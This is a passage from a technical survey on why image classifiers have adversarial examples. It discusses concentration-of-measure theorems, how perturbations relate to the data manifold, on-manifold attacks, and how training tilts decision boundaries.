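where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only about doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different architectures, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance came close to this limit.

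The limit disappears if the model makes no errors, which one of the three architectures could achieve. Its units square their inputs, which makes the decision boundary an ellipsoid with 500 axes. The network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients, one per axis, lie between 0.59 and 1. Training on unlimited data produced such a network, and it had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, 325 of the coefficients fell outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was around 10⁻²⁰. Their effects average out at a random point, but an attacker can move the point along the worst axes. Even a network that started out perfect acquired adversarial examples with further training, while its average loss kept falling.

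With high-dimensional inputs, a model can therefore be right almost always without having learned the correct rule. The attack on the ReLU network found no errors when the inputs had fewer than 100 dimensions.

The experiment also shows that a model can fail on inputs that lie on the data manifold. But these spheres have a codimension of 1, while a class of CIFAR-10 images has a codimension of more than 3,000, so far more directions lead off the image manifold.

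### From spheres to images

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space with the concentration property, including the cube. Their proof uses concentration twice, first to show that the neighbourhood of a small error set fills half of the space, and then to show that the neighbourhood of that half fills almost all of it.

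Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem for the cube of possible images that does not require the classifier to make any errors beforehand. Suppose it gives some label, say "cat", to no more than half of the cube. The other labels then cover at least half, and by concentration only a tiny volume of the cube lies further than ε from them. A cat image is safe from attack only inside this volume. How many cat images fit there depends on how densely they can be packed. If U is the highest density of cat images anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread, then a random cat image is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label with a probability of at least

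1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The theorem as printed has −2πε² in the exponent, but the proof gives −πε².)

If cat images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and the formula would give 99.3% for ε = 1. A full-budget perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74, which is more than 1, so practically every image would be open to attack, whatever the classifier. For the more common L∞ budgets, the theorem guarantees very little. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match this weak bound, so a better proof would not improve it much.

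In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that a smooth function generates images from a list of random, normally distributed numbers, instead of assuming that images are spread over the cube. They applied concentration to that list. They also showed that, under this assumption, two accurate classifiers must share some of their adversarial perturbations.

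### Three definitions

These theorems do not all define an adversarial example the same way. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, distinguishes three definitions. In the table, x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the model's answer and c the correct answer.

| Definition | Condition | Who uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Fawzi and colleagues |
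| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Gilmer and colleagues, Mahloujifar and colleagues |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Shafahi and colleagues |

The three conditions coincide when the model classifies a clear photograph correctly and the change is too small to notice, because the correct answer stays the same. They can differ when a small change alters the correct answer. Suppose someone has written a 3 so carelessly that a slight change makes it an 8, and a perfect classifier changes its answer accordingly. The altered digit counts as an adversarial example under "changed prediction" and "corrupted instance", but not under "error region", because the classifier made no mistake.

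If classes filled the cube, most images would lie close to a true border between classes, where a perfect classifier should change its answer. So the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not prove that classifiers must make mistakes. The error-region theorems do concern mistakes, but they apply only to a model that already makes some.

Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that their result holds for any classifier, including human vision. If small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many random inputs, so human perception may be evidence against the theorem's assumption.

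### Why random noise finds so few errors

As in the linear score, the small changes in random noise mostly cancel, so a network can withstand a lot of noise and still have an error close by. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed how the two are related. Suppose the decision boundary is flat, and noise with a standard deviation of σ per input value causes errors in a share μ of the noisy copies of an image. The distance from the clean image to the boundary is then exactly

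d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, the distance d to the boundary is 0.23. The length of the noise is about σ√n, so it grows with the number of input values n, which does not appear in the formula for d. In three dimensions the noise has a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54, or 24 times that distance. In this example, high dimension lengthens the noise that a model tolerates without bringing the boundary closer, so an adversarial perturbation looks surprisingly short by comparison.

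Ford and colleagues compared the formula with real networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the noise level at which the network misclassified each image 1% of the time, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images the two values were close to the relation for a flat boundary, though the match is rough in individual cases. For one photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", which would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, but an attack allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

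Some researchers have concluded that adversarial examples are unsurprising given how often networks err on noisy images. But the geometry does not explain why networks make those errors when people can still recognise the images.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how likely a random test is to reveal a nearby error. If a flat boundary lies at a distance ε and the tester draws random perturbations from a ball of radius δ, the chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

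½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is about one in ten million.

They also found that high dimension can make a classifier accurate and vulnerable at the same time. Two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart overlap almost completely in three dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies at most about two in a million points drawn uniformly from the balls. But typical points are only about 0.05 from the boundary, so pushing one slightly farther than that, straight towards the boundary, changes its predicted label.

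Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and could attack about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. Perturbations up to twice as long as the adversarial one changed the label of 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. For a standard ImageNet network, the figure was only 2.5% at ten times the length.

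A flat boundary at the measured distance would give an error rate far below 41%, even with 2,000 attempts. Either the boundaries curve towards the images at these distances, or the attack missed some closer errors. In either case, a model can pass thousands of random tests on an image and still have an error close by.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved resistance to attack, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy.

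### Classes that fill almost none of the space

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that the concentration arguments may not apply to natural images. Most points of a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but natural images need not be typical points, and they could all sit near the middle of their class's region.

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends heavily on this, through the factor U. If each value of a cat image can take only the middle half of its range, the cat images fit into 1/2³⁰⁷² of the CIFAR-10 cube. U is then at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points of the cube. Even if each value could take 99% of its range, ε would have to reach about 3, nearly twice the length of a full-budget perturbation.

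Shafahi and colleagues tested whether dimension itself matters by copying pixels to enlarge MNIST digits, much as Tanay and Griffin had. They proved that the best possible classifier for digits twice as wide tolerates perturbations exactly twice as long in the L2 norm, so the larger digits are no easier to attack in principle. With ordinary training, networks for the larger digits were more vulnerable, but with adversarial training, the networks' tolerance doubled as predicted. They then compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

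Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out when a robust classifier can exist. It is possible only if at least one class is localised, which means that nearly all of its images fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows, at a rate that depends on the attacker's budget. If the regions of different classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier certainly exists. (They call such classes "concentrated", which is confusing, because concentration of measure works best when classes are spread out.)

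The concentric spheres are a simple example. Both have zero volume, and they are 0.3 apart. A rule that separates points by whether their distance from the centre is above or below 1.15 still classifies them correctly after any perturbation shorter than 0.15. The problem therefore allows a robust solution, and the ReLU network's adversarial examples came from what it had learned.

### The same pictures at several resolutions

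Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested both the assumption about classes and the prediction about dimension. Earlier studies had mostly compared different datasets or enlarged small images, which adds no detail. They started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, or between 12,288 and 480,000 values. They used three datasets:

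- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

To measure localisation, they drew the smallest box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least. They wrote the volume of the box as e^(−λn), so a class is localised if λ is above zero, and a larger λ means stronger localisation. The typical side of the box is then e^(−λ) of the full brightness range.

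| Dataset | λ at 32 pixels a side | λ at 96 pixels a side | Typical side at 32 | Typical side at 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Classes therefore become more localised as resolution rises. With these values of λ, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per value is above about 0.25, which means changing a typical value by half its range. The attacks in the study needed a mean squared change of less than 0.005 to fool a network on 90% of the images, even when the attacker chose the wrong label in advance.

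The exact values of λ are uncertain. A box requires more images than it has dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made dozens of altered copies of every picture by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. For VegSeed, this turned 300 photographs per class into at least 30,000. A larger set of real photographs might fill a bigger box, but the box would have to be enormously bigger to make the theorem useful.

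If concentration were the whole explanation, we might expect stronger localisation to make attacks harder. One experiment tested this on 192 networks, covering every combination of four architectures, four training setups, four resolutions and three datasets. The architectures were MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. The training setups were no defence, JPEG compression of the inputs, denoising, and adversarial training. The experiment used a version of PGD to find the smallest mean squared change that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

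The table shows the most robust network at the lowest and the highest resolution. The last two columns follow from the mean squared change.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 → 400 pixels | Typical change in brightness steps | L2 length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ → 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ → 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ → 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

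The mean squared change fell by a factor of 15 for VegSeed, 6 for Food-30 and 23 for ResynthDB. Attacks became easier in the sense that each pixel had to change less. But the perturbation's total L2 length grew, so the errors were no closer to the original images in L2 distance.

The results for the trained networks fall between two simple cases. If the larger images had only repeated the pixels of the smaller ones, fooling the best possible classifiers would have taken the same mean squared change at every size. If the L2 length of the change had stayed the same, as the gradients of untrained networks suggest, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39, because the largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest.

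The number of inputs to the network cannot be the only cause. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 pixels a side, so the network's input always has the same dimension. But the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier on Food-30 fell by a factor of 6.5 as picture resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. One possible reason is that an attacker who controls a more detailed picture can place finer patterns in the resized one.

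Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier gives. They proved that the extra perturbation this requires becomes negligible as n grows, provided that the classifier gives every label at least some fixed share of the cube. In the experiments, a targeted attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one, averaged over target labels, so the perturbation was only 1.5 to 2 times as long. For the hardest target label, it was 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The ratio mostly fell as resolution rose, although for ResynthDB it rose again at the highest resolution. This trend agrees with the theorem but hardly confirms it, because the theorem also assumes that classes are spread out, and the study found that they are not.

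### What is left of the inevitability claim

Adversarial examples are unavoidable for images with added Gaussian noise, because the noise has the concentration property whatever the original image is. Ford and colleagues used this to show that if a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of a misclassified input, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. The five networks they tested were close to this limit, so moving errors much further from noisy images would require making fewer errors on them.

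For natural images, the known limits on robustness are much too loose to explain the errors that attackers find. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. On CIFAR-10, the limit that Fawzi and colleagues calculated allows a classifier to withstand perturbations of up to 10% of an image's norm on three quarters of the images. The ordinary networks they tested fell short of this limit by a factor of more than 400, and an adversarially trained network fell short by a factor of 50.

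Nobody has shown whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable for photographs. Showing that they are avoidable would require measuring how far apart the classes are, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider practically impossible for real images. They leave open whether the growing vulnerability at higher resolution comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

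## How far the changes take an input off the data manifold

Natural images occupy only a tiny part of the input space. This weakens the concentration argument, but it also underlies a different explanation, that the model errs because the attack has pushed the image off the data manifold. Measurements confirm that adversarial perturbations point almost entirely off the manifold, but so do nearly all other changes to an image, and most of those are harmless.

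### What chance alone predicts

At any image on a k-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional space, we can choose perpendicular axes so that the first k run along the manifold and the other n − k point away from it. If a perturbation has length 1 and a random direction, the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and each square averages 1/n because all directions are equally likely. The first k squares therefore add up to k/n on average, so the component along the manifold is about √(k/n) times as long as the whole perturbation.

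CIFAR-10 images have n = 3,072 dimensions. If the manifold has k = 128 dimensions, the size of one autoencoder that researchers have used to approximate it, about 4% (128/3,072) of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold. A random perturbation with the full-budget length of 1.74 moves the image about 0.36 along the manifold and 1.70 away from it, at an angle of 78 degrees to it. If k is 20, closer to the estimates for a single class, the share is 0.7% and the angle is 85 degrees.

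Any direction chosen without regard to the manifold is therefore almost perpendicular to it. To learn anything from the angle of an adversarial perturbation, we have to compare it with the angles of such directions.

### Why training points do not cover their surroundings

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples largely to high codimension. To withstand every perturbation up to a length ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. This region forms a tube around the manifold, like a three-dimensional rope around a one-dimensional thread. The manifold may have only 20 dimensions, but the tube always has all n dimensions of the input space.

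Suppose each training point fixes the classifier's answer within a ball of radius ε around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how many of these balls are needed to cover the manifold and the tube. For a flat square with sides of 20 and ε = 1, a grid of 225 points covers the square, whatever the dimension n of the surrounding space. Covering the tube takes at least 64n points, which is about 196,000 when n is 3,072. In that space, the 225 balls fill at most 0.12% of the tube.

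This happens because nearly all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge. With 3,072 dimensions, half of the volume lies more than 0.9997 from the square. By Pythagoras' theorem, a ball of radius 1 around a training point reaches that distance from the square only within about 0.02 of the spot directly above the point. For a flat manifold of k dimensions, the minimum number of points grows roughly as the codimension to the power k/2. If k is 20, doubling the codimension multiplies that number by about a thousand.

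So the training data leave the classifier's answers undetermined in almost all of the tube, but those answers can still be right. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, can be right throughout the tube with far fewer points than a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls, because moving an input straight off the manifold hardly changes which training point is closest. For two parallel flat manifolds of k dimensions, the method that relies on the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many points.

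Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of adding dimensions on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, and 1,000 training points on each. As they raised the codimension to 500, ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled practically all of the altered points correctly. The attacks targeted the networks, so this was an easier test for the nearest-neighbour classifier. On MNIST, an attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers succeeded, though some of the altered digits began to look like the wrong digit to people too.

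In another experiment, they adversarially trained networks on two parallel squares, using perturbations of size up to 1. At high codimension, perturbations within that limit still fooled the networks. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reports better average results at high codimension when each training point covers the whole region closest to it instead of a ball. That region extends much further off the manifold than the ball does.

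*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that a larger gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions of the data makes two-layer ReLU networks more vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations, but does not affect their accuracy on natural data.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of FGSM perturbations on the circles. The table's figures for random directions follow from the geometry alone.

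| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At low codimension, the attacks clearly favour off-manifold directions. But at a codimension of 500, random directions are even closer to perpendicular to the manifold than the adversarial ones. Image classifiers work at codimensions in the thousands, where a nearly perpendicular perturbation isn't evidence that an attack favours off-manifold directions.

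### Measurements on image classifiers

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, made the comparison with random directions for real images, as part of a wider account of how training shapes decision boundaries. Nobody has an exact description of the natural image manifold, so they approximated it with autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a code of k numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface with at most k dimensions. The measurement had four steps:

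1. Encode an image and decode the result to get a reconstruction.
2. Change one number of the code slightly, decode again, and record how the reconstruction changes. Repeat this for all k numbers.
3. Treat the k recorded changes as the local directions along the manifold.
4. Attack the image with PGD under an L2 budget, stop as soon as the label changes, and split the perturbation into its on-manifold and off-manifold components.

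They then divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold component. A higher ratio means that a larger share of the perturbation is off-manifold. For random perturbations, the expected ratio is √(n/k).

| Dataset | k | Ratio, random | Ratio, adversarial | On-manifold share of squared length, random | On-manifold share of squared length, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
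| MNIST | 16 | 7 | 3.68 | 2.0% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2.4% | 3.3% |

The adversarial perturbations were slightly more off-manifold than random ones on CIFAR-10, slightly less on ImageNet, and much less on MNIST. Shamir and colleagues suggested that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier can do well on it.

Shamir and colleagues also added only the change's on-manifold component to the image and measured how far it raised the wrong class's score relative to the right one's. This component produced 8% of the full change's effect on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. They concluded that the networks respond mainly to the off-manifold component.

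These percentages are close to the shares of squared length in the table, as the linear argument predicts. When a perturbation follows the gradient, each component contributes to the effect in proportion to its squared length. A gradient with no relation to the manifold would give about 2%, 4% and 2%, so the figures are not evidence of special sensitivity to off-manifold changes.

Shamir and colleagues projected every step of the attacks to keep them on or off the manifold. For a linear classifier, an attack restricted to on-manifold directions has to move the input further than an unrestricted attack, by exactly the ratio in the earlier table. The √(n/k) rule of Fawzi and colleagues gives the corresponding factor for k random directions.

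| Dataset | Off-manifold attack, distance relative to unrestricted | On-manifold attack, distance relative to unrestricted | Linear prediction for on-manifold | Prediction for k random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.03 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.02 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

An attack that stays on the manifold has to change the input several times as much, mainly because the attacker has so few directions to choose from. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the directions along the manifold were about as useful to the attacker as the same number of random directions. On MNIST, they were about twice as useful.

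The off-manifold perturbations resembled noise around the object, while the on-manifold perturbations changed features that a person would recognise. One that turned a plane into a bird recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. On-manifold directions are rare, which may explain why ordinary adversarial perturbations look meaningless.

### Why leaving the manifold is not enough

The unrestricted attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 images at an average distance of about 0.30. Given the ratios above, an adversarial perturbation of length 0.30 takes an image about 0.295 off the manifold, and a random one of the same length takes it about 0.294 off. The adversarial perturbation changes the label, but the random tests by Sutton and colleagues showed that the random one almost never does.

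By the √n argument, the random perturbation typically has only about 1/55 of the effect of one that follows the gradient, because it is poorly aligned with the gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) isolates the effect of alignment by blending an adversarial direction with a random one while keeping the L2 length fixed. In classifiers with a randomised defence, the protection from randomness depended closely on the angle between the attacker's perturbation and the best possible one.

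On ImageNet, the unrestricted attack succeeded at an average L2 distance of only about 0.15. Rounding a photograph to whole brightness steps shifts each value by up to half a step and moves the image about 0.44, again almost entirely off the manifold. Classifiers handle this rounding in every image file they read. These adversarial examples therefore lie well within the thickness that rounding alone gives the data.

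Training can also make a network less sensitive to off-manifold changes. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) compared how strongly networks respond to noise along the manifold and away from it. Networks trained for robustness, whether by adversarial training, penalising large gradients or averaging over noise, responded less to the off-manifold noise. Srinivas and colleagues also proved that, for small random noise, a network is robust off the manifold exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the manifold. The effect of off-manifold noise on the output therefore depends on both the size and direction of the gradient.

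Being off the manifold is thus not sufficient for an error, but a weaker causal claim is still plausible. Training data constrain a network little in off-manifold directions, so the gradient may be larger there than it needs to be. Because there are so many such directions, this could account for much of the vulnerability. If the CIFAR-10 network ignored all off-manifold changes, an attacker would have to use on-manifold perturbations, which had an average length of 1.87 instead of 0.30. A length of 1.87 is slightly more than the L2 length of the usual full-budget perturbation.

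### How well autoencoders approximate the manifold

The weak point of the 2021 measurements is the quality of the autoencoders. Shamir and colleagues reported the average L2 distance between images and their reconstructions:

| Dataset | Reconstruction error | Adversarial perturbation | Error ÷ perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.88 | 0.30 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 38.8 | 0.15 | 260 |

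The reported mean squared errors imply distances of only about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even the smaller distances are longer than the perturbations.

The local directions therefore belong to an approximate copy that is further from the image than the decision boundary is. Autoencoders tend to lose fine texture, so some changes that count as off-manifold here may occur among natural photographs. The manifold's dimension is also uncertain. The autoencoders used 128 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, far more than Pope and colleagues estimated. Shamir and colleagues acknowledged that they may have overestimated the dimension k. But Salvatore and colleagues point out that the two-nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the sample is exponentially large.

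Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, avoided the reconstruction error by using the autoencoder's outputs as the data. For one dataset, they generated 1,024-pixel images of digits from codes of 10 numbers, so every image lay exactly on a known 10-dimensional surface. A random direction has about a tenth of its length along such a surface. For CIFAR-10, they replaced the images with reconstructions from codes of 144 numbers. On all six of their datasets, the gradients of ordinary networks had a larger share of their length along the manifold than random directions would.

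This is evidence against a general preference for off-manifold directions. Shamir and colleagues measured a small preference on CIFAR-10, but the images were different, and networks may behave differently on simplified images. Bordt and colleagues also observed that the gradient became less aligned with the manifold during ordinary training, as networks fitted the labels more closely.

Diffusion models may allow better measurements. They generate images by removing noise step by step, guided by a learned function called the score, which points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses how the score changes as the image moves to distinguish directions along the manifold from directions away from it. *GeoEdit* (2026) passes many small random changes through a diffusion model and finds the main directions in which the resulting images vary. Both papers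 use these directions to generate or edit images. Researchers could apply the same methods to adversarial perturbations to check the 2021 figures without compressing each image into a short code.

### Errors on the manifold

Adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold, as Gilmer and colleagues had found with their concentric spheres. Stutz, Hein and Schiele looked for such examples in images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), starting with a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They used a program to shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so six numbers determine the image for a given letter and font.

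They first ran ordinary PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They obtained the same result on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, using a rough approximation of the manifold. Random perturbations would again give nearly the same result, because with six on-manifold directions out of 784, a random perturbation has 99.6% of its length off the manifold.

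Stutz and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect gradients to point off the manifold more than they would by chance. If a well-trained network's loss is constant along the manifold, it can rise only in other directions, so the loss gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. The measurements by Bordt and colleagues do not directly contradict this, because they concern class scores, which can still vary where the loss is close to zero.

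To make on-manifold attacks, Stutz and colleagues changed the numbers that generate an image instead of changing its pixels directly. They could alter the true position, size and angle of the letters. For EMNIST, pictures of clothing and pictures of faces, they trained a separate generator for each class, so that an altered 8 would still be an 8. They then used PGD to search for a small change to the generator's input that made the classifier err. Such errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they found some in all four datasets. One altered 8 had lost its tail, and one pullover had lost its collar. Most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

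Stutz and colleagues argued that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, like the mistakes a model makes on a test set. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number of images grew and test errors became rarer, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, and it stayed near 100% in simple fully connected networks. This suggests that the two kinds of error have different causes.

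These "ordinary" errors can still be rare. On the concentric spheres, they were so rare that millions of random test points revealed none.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks were at least as damaging as ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy of three networks under attacks on the pixels and on a generator's code.

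| Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial, on the code | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, which again suggests two separate problems. But the columns do not show which attack is stronger, because a small change to the code can greatly change many pixels.

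Xiao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by limiting the L2 length of both kinds of perturbation. They calculated the directions in which the training images of each class vary most and least. An attack restricted to the 500 directions with the most variation reduced a standard network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the 500 with the least. An attack that could use all directions reduced it to about 5%. High-variance directions are a crude stand-in for the manifold, since moving a photograph along one of them may not produce another natural photograph. Still, the result agrees with the finding that gradients lie slightly more along the manifold than chance predicts. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) likewise defines on- and off-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them.

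More recent attacks use diffusion models, whose images are far more realistic. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes several, including DiffAttack, which changes a diffusion model's internal representation of an image, and AdvDiff, which steers the generation process towards a wrong label. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises an image's representation in a pretrained diffusion model's autoencoder, without running the full diffusion process. These attacks keep an image close to what the generator can produce, but the image may still lie off the manifold of natural images.

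Some attackers deliberately allow inputs to leave a generator's manifold. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats a search confined to the generator's k dimensions as too limited. Its method adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, which gives up to 2k dimensions to search. The resulting image may lie off the generator's manifold, but the perturbation still has the structure of a change between realistic images.

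The gap between generated and natural images does not matter when the model's task is to recognise generated images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes an attack on a detector of AI-generated pictures. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, starts each picture from random noise, and the attack adjusts this noise until the detector classifies the finished picture as a real photograph. The picture comes straight from the generator, so it stays on the manifold of generated images and "AI-generated" remains the correct label. The altered pictures were as realistic as the generator's usual output.

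## Why training leaves decision boundaries close to the data

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs at the training images. If those images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, many decision boundaries classify them equally well and differ only in how they continue off the manifold. A boundary might leave the manifold at a right angle, so that moving an image straight off the manifold never changes its label, or it might run so close to the manifold that a tiny step takes the image across the boundary. Ordinary training tends to produce boundaries that a small step off the manifold will cross. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this, which differ in their predictions about regularisation, initial weights and longer training.

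### Tilting a flat boundary

Tanay and Griffin showed that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples and explained why some do. They compare linear classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, perpendicular to the line that joins them. Any other flat boundary through the midpoint is closer to both averages.

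The deviation angle δ of a linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and the difference between the class averages. If the averages are a distance D apart and the boundary passes through their midpoint, each average lies (D/2)·cos δ from the boundary. This distance is greatest, at D/2, when δ is zero. It falls to half of that at 60 degrees and to about a twentieth at 87 degrees.

A large deviation angle need not cost much accuracy. Suppose the data hardly vary along some direction z, which is perpendicular to the difference between the averages. To tilt the boundary along z means to give the weights a larger component in that direction. Let θ be 0 degrees when the weights ignore z and 90 degrees when they depend on z alone. If the data form a normally distributed cloud centred on the boundary, with variance v_z along z and v in the direction of the other weights, a tilt from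 θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of a share

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ]

In Tanay and Griffin's example, v_z is a millionth of v, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees. The square root of v_z/v is 0.001 and the tangents of the two angles are 0.158 and 6.31, so the share of labels that change is about (0.00631 − 0.00016)/π, or 0.2%. If the weights otherwise point along the difference between the averages, the same tilt brings the boundary 6.3 times closer to the averages. Tilting from 9 to 89.1 degrees would bring it 63 times closer and change 2% of the labels. The tilt from 9 to 81 degrees would change 40% of the labels if the data varied equally in both directions, and none if the data did not vary along z.

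A tilted classifier can still be accurate, and Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting. They trained linear SVMs to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with seven strengths of regularisation. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weaker regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose. The weights began to look like random noise as they shifted into directions in which the digits vary little. They never shifted into directions in which the training digits do not vary at all, because those directions cannot help fit the training data.

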